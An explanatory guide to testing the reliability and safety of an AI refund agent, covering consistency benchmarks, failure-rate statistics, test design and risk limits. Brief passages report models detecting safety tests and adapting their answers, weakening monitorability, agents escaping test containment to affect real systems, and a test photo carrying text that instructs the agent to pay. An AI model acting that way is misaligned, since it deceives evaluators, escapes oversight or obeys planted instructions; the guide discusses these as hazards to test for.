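Rabanser and colleagues leave the bias in because they want to describe the runs they observed. Their preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so one failure in five runs scored the same as two. They explain the correction on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard where they publish their scores. Anyone who quotes their consistency figures should check that the figures date from after the correction.

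A reliability test needs enough different tasks, however many times each one is run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation in an agent's behaviour from uncertainty in the estimate of its performance. If the shop ran ten refund requests a thousand times each, it would know the agent's success rate on those ten almost exactly but know little about its performance on other customer requests.

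A single run can mislead even when the average looks stable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports reruns of 50 tasks that already had a recorded benchmark score. The share of tasks whose result varied ranged from 18 per cent for the model it calls GPT-Sol to 46 per cent for Sonnet, but the comparison is rough because the models had different mixes of recorded passes and failures. Recorded passes tended to score lower when rerun and recorded failures higher, so the mean score over all tasks rose by 0.03 at most.

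In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's results varied between runs on about a quarter. Differences between runs of the same task accounted for 22 per cent of the variance in its scores. Most of that came from a minority of tasks, and scores on the median task hardly changed. It therefore makes sense to do extra runs on requests that have already given mixed results and on those where a mistake would be serious.

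### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study used two benchmarks, with 165 questions from GAIA and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. The GAIA questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, which is closer to the refund agent's work.

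The protocol runs each task five times under identical conditions. It then repeats the tasks with five paraphrases of the instructions, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Another round changes the format of data and tools, for example by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". A further round injects faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 per cent of tool calls. Each robustness score is the accuracy under the changed condition divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, the agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

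The table gives results for five models from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Each cell shows the GAIA figure first and the τ-bench figure second.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7%; 59.0% | 0.73; 0.73 | 0.69; 0.83 | 0.63; 0.60 | 0.77; 0.53 |
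| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5%; 71.8% | 0.73; 0.66 | 0.82; 0.79 | 0.71; 0.77 | 0.75; 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2%; 82.1% | 0.83; 0.79 | 0.86; 0.84 | 0.79; 0.83 | 0.72; 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2%; 80.8% | 0.84; 0.86 | 0.88; 0.92 | 0.79; 0.81 | 0.57; 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8%; 79.5% | 0.60; 0.83 | 0.91; 1.00 | 0.88; 0.89 | 0.76; 0.72 |

Consistency depended heavily on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a combined consistency score, covering outcomes, actions and costs, of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. A shop therefore can't assume that a model will be as consistent at handling refunds as it is on a general benchmark. High consistency doesn't imply competence either. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9 per cent of the tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 matched the best score. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were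 often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

The τ-bench scores are less precise than they look. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but the published figures fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent equals 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of 26 tasks, and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts gives that percentage. Its outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to 21 tasks with the same result in every run and five with split results. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3 per cent, or 47 successes, and an outcome consistency of 0.795, which corresponds to six split tasks. Accuracy therefore improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but the gain in consistency amounts to one fewer split task and could easily be chance.

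The study also gave separate scores for whether an agent uses the same types of action in each run and whether it takes them in the same order. Agents did noticeably better on types than on order. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.82 for types and 0.61 for order on GAIA. Order can matter a great deal in a refund. If an agent looks up the purchase before paying the refund in one run, but pays first in the next, it scores 1 for types and 0 for order, and the second run breaks the shop's rule.

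Costs also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA. The shop might budget for this by stating a maximum cost per request in the contract.

Most models scored close to 1 when the experimenters injected faults or changed data formats. However, the fault test was milder than its 20 per cent fault rate suggests. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before the agent sees an error. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so errors reach the agent on only about 2 per cent of calls. The high scores suggest that most models can handle brief faults, but they are weak evidence about how the models would handle an order database that stays down for an hour.

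Paraphrasing caused more trouble. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading on GAIA can lead an agent to run a different web search, whereas the few valid actions in τ-bench limit the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored only 0.84 on τ-bench, which lowers its accuracy from 82 to about 69 per cent. At the shop, a drop of that size would mean roughly 2,600 more wrong decisions a month because customers word their requests differently from testers. This is why the shop's operating conditions mention typing errors.

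Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is the probability that the agent gave a higher confidence rating to a task it solved than to one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence was closer to its overall success rate but was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. If the refund agent behaved like this, a rule that passed low-confidence requests to staff would catch few of its mistakes. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on both measures, with discrimination rising from 0.57 to 0.72.

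Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, because reliability scores start high and have little room to rise. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the 15 models, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and paraphrasing can't make it much worse. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page shows that the model solved a fifth of the tasks but still received 0.70 for reliability and 1.00 for prompt robustness. The individual measures are more informative, particularly for models of similar accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were about equally accurate on τ-bench, but their discrimination scores were 0.52 and 0.72.

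The dashboard still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026, although the developers have released more capable models since May. The reruns in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October, suggest that run-to-run variation persists, but they use a different method and their results are not a continuation of the Princeton series.

### Why identical requests get different results

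A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often the system chooses a less probable token. At temperature zero it always chooses the most probable one, so the same input should always produce the same output.

In practice, a model often doesn't give the same output for the same input, because computers round numbers as they add them and the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions. Their order can change with how the server schedules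 the work and how many other users' requests it processes in the same batch.

These differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The effect is larger in agents, because one changed word in a search query can bring back a different page, and from then on the two runs work from different information.

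Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that random token choice would not cause variation between runs. They could not do this for the six reasoning models among the 15, which do not let users set a temperature. Some of the variation may also have come from outside the agents, since web pages can change between runs and a simulated customer can phrase an answer differently. They warn that their results may overestimate the reliability achievable by models that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

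The shop cannot control how busy its supplier's servers are, but it can reduce the number of decisions that depend on them. Ordinary code can check whether an order is within 90 days and calculate the amount due. The agent then only has to interpret the customer's message, so variation in its output can no longer change the amount.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability because current models are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, and researchers will keep designing harder ones. Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so measuring reliability separately is a waste of effort. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that is right every time, since such an agent is trivially consistent.

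The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency, because average accuracy sets a minimum for outcome consistency. If accuracy is a, consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80 per cent, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. The erratic agent has the lowest consistency possible at its accuracy. Higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency, and a shop's refund requests, unlike benchmarks, don't get harder every year.

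At the shop's target of 99.5 per cent, consistency must be at least 0.98, so reporting it would add little. All-of-five success still distinguishes agents a little. An agent whose failures are spread evenly over all requests scores 0.995 to the fifth power, or 0.975, and misses the 99 per cent target. An agent that always fails on the same requests scores 0.995 and passes. The shop wants the second agent because its engineers can find those requests and fix or divert them.

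The argument does not apply to robustness. An agent that is right on 99.5 per cent of tidy test messages may be right on far fewer of the messages customers send, and no formula gives the second rate from the first. Capability measures also tend to ignore side effects. Pan and colleagues, citing 2026 papers by Raj and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, object that such measures do not give the probability that a system will work correctly and without unacceptable side effects over repeated use.

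*GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a study by the vendor Toloka, illustrates the problem of side effects. Toloka reviewed 153 workflows whose results had changed sharply after an upgrade to GPT-5.6. Two-thirds of the cases that got worse involved a wrong written value or a surplus action, such as a duplicate ticket or further changes after the correct one. For the refund agent, a surplus action could be a second payment. But all eleven of the other upgrades within a model family that Toloka compared improved the results, and Toloka could not rule out that the provider's servers had changed between its measurements. A newer model will probably be better, but the shop should rerun its reliability tests before switching.

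### When variety is useful

Another objection is that people sometimes want different results from the same request. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ten ideas every time would score perfectly for consistency but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and let users of their measures reweight or leave out any that conflict with an application's purpose. They also note that an agent trying different routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle than one following a fixed plan.

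A reliability requirement should specify exactly what must stay the same. The refund agent can vary the wording of its replies, and if one way of finding an order fails, it should try another. But the decision and the amount must not vary, and the lookup must always come before the payment. If the shop measured the consistency of everything the agent did, it would penalise harmless differences in phrasing and might lead its engineers to build a more rigid agent that stops after the first failed lookup.

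## Testing whether the system meets its requirements

The shop's requirement allows the refund agent at most 100 failures in 20,000 requests, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. Before launch, the shop has no live requests to count, so it has to estimate the rate from a test. It needs to choose cases that represent real use, set the pass mark, and then run the cases. It also needs to test the agent at the limits of its operating conditions, report how uncertain the result is, and state which changes would invalidate the result.

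### Planning the test

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for building an assessment around whatever an organisation wants to learn. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists. The shop might apply them like this:

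| Stage | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Asks whether the agent can decide refunds of up to $50 without review |
| Define and construct | Chooses the requests, the measures and the pass mark |
| Apply and measure | Runs the requests and records decisions and tool calls |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Decides what the results support and what the test left out |

In NIST's terms, the assessment uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts of interest. A day of simulated requests could be an Event, the script that compares payments with the correct amounts a Tool, and payment accuracy a Block. The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, approves of this because organisations can become very good at completing an assessment without assessing the right risk. But two suppliers can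 both follow the framework and produce results that a buyer can't compare.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces AI 800-2, a narrower draft about tests in which software gives a model fixed tasks and scores its answers. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends such tests for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Refund decisions mostly qualify, since software can compare each payment with the correct one, but people have to judge whether a reply is tactful. NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until March 2026 and on the TEVV-Athlon draft until October, so a contract that cites either should identify the draft version.

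The shop's best source of test cases is its own past requests. A random sample of last year's messages will include typing errors, January returns and muddled complaints, which a clerk would probably leave out if asked to write "typical" requests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also advises evaluators to match real use as closely as is practical, and to inspect test items by hand. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

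The mix of test cases matters as much as their realism. Suppose the agent fails on 2 per cent of requests about damaged goods and 0.2 per cent of the rest. If damaged goods account for a tenth of live requests, the overall failure rate is 0.38 per cent and the agent meets its target. If they made up half of the test cases, the measured rate would be 1.1 per cent, and the shop would reject an agent that was good enough. If the test included too few of them, the shop could accept an agent that misses the target.

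Every line of the requirement also needs a test. According to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), engineers can rarely say which requirements have no test. The paper proposes linking each requirement to a metric, an acceptance criterion and specific test cases. The refund agent's test cases have to cover the payment, the 15-minute limit and the rule that the lookup comes before the payment. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly covers the agent's intermediate steps and tool calls.

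### How many requests a claim needs

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of requests, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a run that good would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

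The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So 300 refunds without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 are needed to support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000.

If the agent fails once during the test, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

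The solution is about 4.74/n, so supporting the claim "below 1 in 10,000" now takes about 47,000 requests. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Failures in the test | Requests for "below 1%" | Requests for "below 0.5%" | Requests for "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 950 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 3,400 | 170,000 |

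The shop could therefore support its 0.5 per cent target with 600 requests without a failure, but this short test would reject many good agents. An agent that fails on 0.25 per cent of requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. If the shop runs 3,400 requests and allows up to ten failures, the same agent has about a 76 per cent chance of passing. An agent exactly at the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing either test. The longer test is worth paying for because it is much less likely to reject a good agent.

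As with its failure target, the shop has to fix the number of requests (3,400) and the number of failures allowed (ten) before it starts, so that nobody adds requests after an eleventh failure. Testing several versions also raises the chance of a lucky pass. If the supplier submits ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The shop should ask how many versions the supplier tried, and test the chosen one again on new requests.

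Repeated runs of the same request do not count as independent trials. If the agent does the same thing every time, running 60 requests five times each gives 300 clean runs but only 60 pieces of evidence, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5 per cent instead of 1. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on similar questions outside the set. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The shop needs to measure generalised accuracy because next month's customers will send different messages from last year's.

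Repeated runs show how failures are distributed. NIST found that a group of AI models averaged about 83 per cent on both word problems involving small tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. NIST separated the two kinds of variation with a generalised linear mixed model, which also estimates how hard each question is. The statistical model often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

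Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic part of the protocol, whereas the draft presents their number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Testing the refund agent requires repeated runs because the agent must reach the right outcome in all five runs for 99 per cent of test requests. All five runs of a request count as one trial, so the shop could run 1,700 of the 3,400 requests four more times and allow up to ten requests to fail. That makes 10,200 runs in all, about half a month's traffic.

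A test report should give the upper bound on the failure rate as well as the observed rate. For example, the shop could report that version 4 of the agent failed on seven of 3,400 randomly chosen requests, an observed rate of 0.2 per cent with an upper bound of 0.39 per cent. The report should also give the date, the conditions and the name of whoever is responsible. The EU's AI Act requires dated and signed test logs for high-risk systems. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a signed log takes little effort and makes it harder to replace an awkward result later.

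### Stressing the boundaries

A random sample contains few of the situations in which an agent is most likely to go wrong. The operating conditions allow the order tool to fail on up to 1 per cent of lookups. At that rate, with one lookup per request, a test of 3,400 requests would include only about 34 failures. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing representative conditions first and then deliberately testing the boundaries.

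They describe three ways to make failures appear sooner. Testers can increase the rate of use, for example by sending a month of refund requests in a day to see whether the payment queue jams. They can make the inputs harder, with contradictory messages, two claims for the same parcel, or a photograph containing text that instructs the agent to pay. They can also disturb the environment by taking the order database offline for an hour or renaming a field in its replies. In each case, testers should check whether the agent paid the right amount, stayed within its permissions, and handed the request over when it could not decide.

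The shop should keep these results apart from the main failure rate. If the agent fails on 20 of 300 hostile messages, that 7 per cent rate doesn't apply to live use as a whole, because few customers are hostile. To estimate how many live failures a condition causes, the shop has to multiply the failure rate under that condition by how often the condition occurs. Suppose the agent handles all 300 test requests correctly when the lookup is faulty. Its failure rate during faults is then below 1 per cent, and since faults affect at most 1 per cent of requests, they should add no more than about two failures a month.

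### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are too serious for a limit of 0.5 per cent. The shop might require that the agent reveal another customer's data in fewer than one request in a million. Demonstrating this through ordinary use would take 3 million requests without a disclosure, or twelve and a half years at 20,000 requests a month. The supplier will have replaced the model many times by then, and the count would restart with each replacement.

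Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule above, claiming to have met that target requires 3 billion flight hours without such an error, which would take one aircraft flying day and night about 342,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

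Butler and Finelli also considered using several separately written programs to check each other. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million uses. But confirming that the failures are independent takes about as much testing as before. The same objection applies to using a second AI agent to check the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

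Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), considered how much confidence a clean record justifies. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, a program that has run for a time t without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for a further time s without failing. After 20,000 clean requests, there is therefore only an even chance that the next 20,000 will be clean too. Someone who also knows that the payment tool is designed to block certain errors can reasonably be more confident than the record alone justifies.

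Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

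Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. That was less than half of the 275 million miles required, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Crashes that cause serious injury are more common than deaths, so the same mileage supported a firmer conclusion about them. Waymo reported about 90 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The shop could similarly count every attempt to open the wrong customer's record, including those the software blocks. Such attempts are useful warnings, although the rare leak might have a different cause.

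Targeted tests can also reduce the number of trials. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and the agent handles 3,000 simulated impostors without revealing anything. Its failure rate with impostors is then below 1 in 1,000, which implies fewer than one leak in a million requests overall. The shop would have needed 3 million ordinary requests to show the same. This conclusion holds only if the agent leaks only to impostors and the simulated impostors resemble real ones. Real impostors change their methods when one stops working, so the simulated ones will resemble them less over time.

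### Counts, mileage and apparent improvement

Once a system is in use, its operators can count failures directly, but the counts can be misleading in other ways. Companies testing self-driving cars on public roads in California had to report disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with their analysis of 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

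| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope | Adjusted standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Zoox had about seven times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo, although Waymo had the most in total, almost four times as many as Zoox. The figures imply that Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox fewer than 100,000, so ranking the two companies by raw count would put them in the wrong order.

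To look for improvement, Pan and colleagues modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where α sets a company's starting rate and the slope β is the monthly change in the logarithm of that rate. Waymo's slope of −0.021 means about 2 per cent fewer disengagements per mile each month, or a fall of almost 40 per cent over the two years.

That fall could be due to chance, so it has to be compared with the standard error, which measures how much the estimated slope would typically vary by chance. The simplest model assumes that disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, in which events are independent and the variance of a count equals its mean. Under this model, Waymo's standard error is 0.011, which puts the slope 1.9 standard errors below zero. If there were no real trend, a slope at least that far from zero would still occur about 6 per cent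 of the time, so the evidence for improvement was already borderline.

The counts varied more than the Poisson model predicts. For Waymo, the variance was 2.03 times the predicted value, perhaps because disengagements clustered in certain months or because the routes and the fleet changed. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. The slope is then 1.3 standard errors below zero. If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least that far from zero about 19 per cent of the time, so the apparent improvement is not distinguishable from no change.

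Waymo may have improved substantially, because the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 5 per cent a month to a rise of about 1 per cent. Pan and colleagues recommend that in such a case the company keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction. But that improvement is a fall in the number of disengagements, not crashes, and the count leaves out anything dangerous a car does without someone taking over.

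The shop can make the same mistakes. Suppose the refund agent fails 100 times on 20,000 requests in November and 110 times on 30,000 in December. Although the number of failures has risen, the failure rate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.37 per cent. If the failures are independent, the fall is 2.2 standard errors and probably real. But if one late delivery van leads to twenty similar claims, the agent may get all twenty wrong. If such clusters double the variance, the fall is only 1.5 standard errors, and the owner should wait for January's figures before concluding that the agent has improved. Clusters also weaken the evidence from a test before launch. With twice the variance, 3,400 requests provide only as much evidence as about 1,700 independent ones.

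### Wrong answers, leaked cases and suspicious models

All these calculations assume that the test marks the agent correctly. The airline part of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, originally had 50 tasks. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If every error had caused the benchmark to reject a correct result, a perfect agent would have scored 52 per cent.

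Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full set of tasks with their results on the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, because an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task, reports high confidence and is marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a wrong answer key can reject the same correct result on every run.

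Labelling errors matter more as the target gets stricter. If clerks mislabel 1 per cent of the shop's 3,400 test requests, about 34 labels will be wrong, but the pass mark allows only ten failures, so a good agent would almost certainly fail. The shop can have two clerks label each request separately and discuss their disagreements, then have someone review every apparent failure. These checks won't catch mistakes that everyone shares. If both clerks believe that "returned" always means the goods are back in the warehouse, they will approve the same wrong payments as the agent.

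Automatic grading can introduce further errors. The International Network advises comparing an automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample. If failures are rare, the shop should add deliberate errors to that sample, because 100 random outputs from an agent with a 0.5 per cent failure rate have a 61 per cent chance of containing no failures. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, ten recorded failures mean twelve or thirteen real ones, and the shop can no longer claim a rate below 0.5 per cent.

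A model may also score well without being able to do the work if it was trained on the benchmark's questions or can look up the answers online. According to Smith, NIST's draft treats internet access during a test as a particularly consequential choice for this reason. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. NIST is launching a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis. However, keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

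At the shop, the test requests are more likely to leak through its own engineers. If they adjust the prompt after each failed test until the same 3,400 requests pass, the agent may have improved little on other requests. Marks reports that NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft warns of this as Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. The engineers should work with one set of requests and save another for the final test. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend generating new variations for each test, with different names, amounts and data formats. This prevents memorisation, but it can't add kinds of request that the generator's designer didn't think of.

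Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave as the evaluators hope instead of as they would in daily use. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaved differently. The suspicion probably matters less when testers check how the refund agent decides whether a lamp is broken than when they check whether it will exceed its payment limit under pressure from a customer. A good result on the payment limit test is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good result on the broken lamp test.

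AIAIAI.FYI recommends realistic tool responses and data, because inconsistencies can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Customers named Test User 1 to Test User 300, all with $40 orders, would be an obvious clue. The shop could instead let the agent process copies of live requests while the staff make the real decisions, with a payment tool that reports success but sends no money. A capable model may still recognise the test, and the shop can't prove that it hasn't. The shop can also monitor the agent in live use, but the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

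Realistic tests also carry risks. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment or used open network connections to affect real systems. They recommend an isolated environment that blocks network access by default and allows connections only to listed targets. For the shop, this means checking, before sending the first test request, that the imitation payment tool cannot connect to the bank.

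### When the result expires

A test result applies to the system and conditions that the shop tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends tying a finding to a defined service or decision process, because a finding about one use does not carry over to a developer's whole brand or model family. If a supplier's agent has handled another shop's refunds well, the shop has a reason to test that agent but still needs to run the test.

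The shop should write the expiry conditions into the test report. Otherwise, a supplier who wants to avoid the cost of retesting can describe almost any change as minor.

| Change | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or refund policy | Repeats the whole test on requests the engineers have not seen |
| New order or payment tool | Repeats the tool-fault tests and a sample of complete requests |
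| Messages in French, or orders older than 90 days | Runs a new test, because the old result never covered them |
| More failures or handovers, with no known change | Stops relying on the result until someone finds the cause |

The last row is there because the customers can change while the agent stays the same. A new product that often breaks, or a fraud that spreads on social media, can make last month's sample unrepresentative. The supplier may also change something on its servers without telling anyone.

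A weekly count of failures can reveal such changes. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, 5,000 requests a week produce 25 failures on average. If the shop sets an alarm to go off at 36 failures, chance alone will trigger it about once in 44 weeks. If the failure rate doubles, the alarm has about a 98 per cent chance of going off in the first week. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms, which waste staff time.

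These figures assume that the staff find every failure, but complaints alone won't reveal them all. A customer whose valid claim was refused will probably write again, but one who received $40 by mistake may well say nothing. The staff therefore need to check a random sample of decisions each week, including payments that nobody has questioned. If they check 500 of the 5,000, they should expect only two or three failures a week, and a doubling to five could easily be due to chance. The shop would therefore need several weeks of checks to notice that its test result no longer held.

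## Setting safety limits and reducing risk

An agent can stay within the shop's limit of 100 failures in 20,000 requests and still lose $50,000 on a single failure. Safety depends on how much harm each failure does, which a count of failures doesn't measure. Safety engineers therefore list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, decide what is tolerable, reduce any risk above that level, and state what risk remains. Guide 51 arranges these steps in a loop because a measure that removes one hazard can introduce another.

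### Hazards and tolerable losses

Suppose the shop starts selling furniture. The $50 limit would send nearly every furniture refund to the staff, so the owner considers letting the agent pay any amount. The engineers try this on copies of a month's requests, using a payment tool that sends no money. The agent breaks a rule on 100 of the 20,000 requests. In 99 cases it refunds $20 too much. In the other it accepts an invalid claim for $500.00, drops the decimal point and pays $50,000. Together these mistakes would have cost

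99 × $20 + $50,000 = $51,980

and the one large payment accounts for 96 per cent of the total.

The shop could have found this hazard before the trial with failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Pan and colleagues adapt it to AI by listing the causes, warning signs and controls for each kind of failure. For unsafe actions, the causes include excess permissions and ambiguous procedures, and the controls include an independent check on each action and a way to reverse it.

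The failure analysis can miss losses that occur when no part fails. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers hazards from gaps in the specification as well as from broken components. Leveson's method of working backwards from each possible loss also covers such cases, so the shop should use it alongside the failure analysis.

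| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Tolerable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small overpayment | About 100 a month | $20 each | $2,500 a month in total |
| Very large payment | Rare, rate unknown | $50,000 or more | No loss above $200 on one order |
| Refund for a parcel that is delivered later | Depends on the courier | The price of the goods | Ten a month |
| Refusal of a valid claim | Estimated from tests | Customer goes without money owed | Staff correct it within two days |
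| Disclosure of another customer's data | Rare, rate unknown | Hard to express in money | Less than one in a million requests |

The trial gives a fair estimate of how often small overpayments happen, but not of how often large ones do. One large overpayment in a month is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate from one every 40 months to more than five a month. The average monthly loss from large overpayments could therefore be between about $1,300, which is less than the small ones cost, and more than $250,000.

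The owner doesn't need to know the rate to decide that a $50,000 loss is unacceptable. Even when the rate is known, the average loss can be misleading. A shop can treat a loss of $2,000 every month as a running cost, but a loss of $50,000 once in 25 months could close it, although the average is the same. The shop therefore needs thresholds for both the largest single loss and the monthly total. NIST advises giving the most urgent priority to risks that could seriously injure or kill people.

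### Removing, limiting and warning

Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing risk. The best is to design the hazard out. If that isn't possible, the designer adds a guard that limits the damage. Information for users, such as a warning, comes last and covers only the risk that remains.

For the refund agent, designing the hazard out could mean having ordinary code copy the amount from the order record, so the agent never types a number and can't misplace a decimal point. The order record may still be wrong, though, and a scratched table may deserve a partial refund that someone has to judge.

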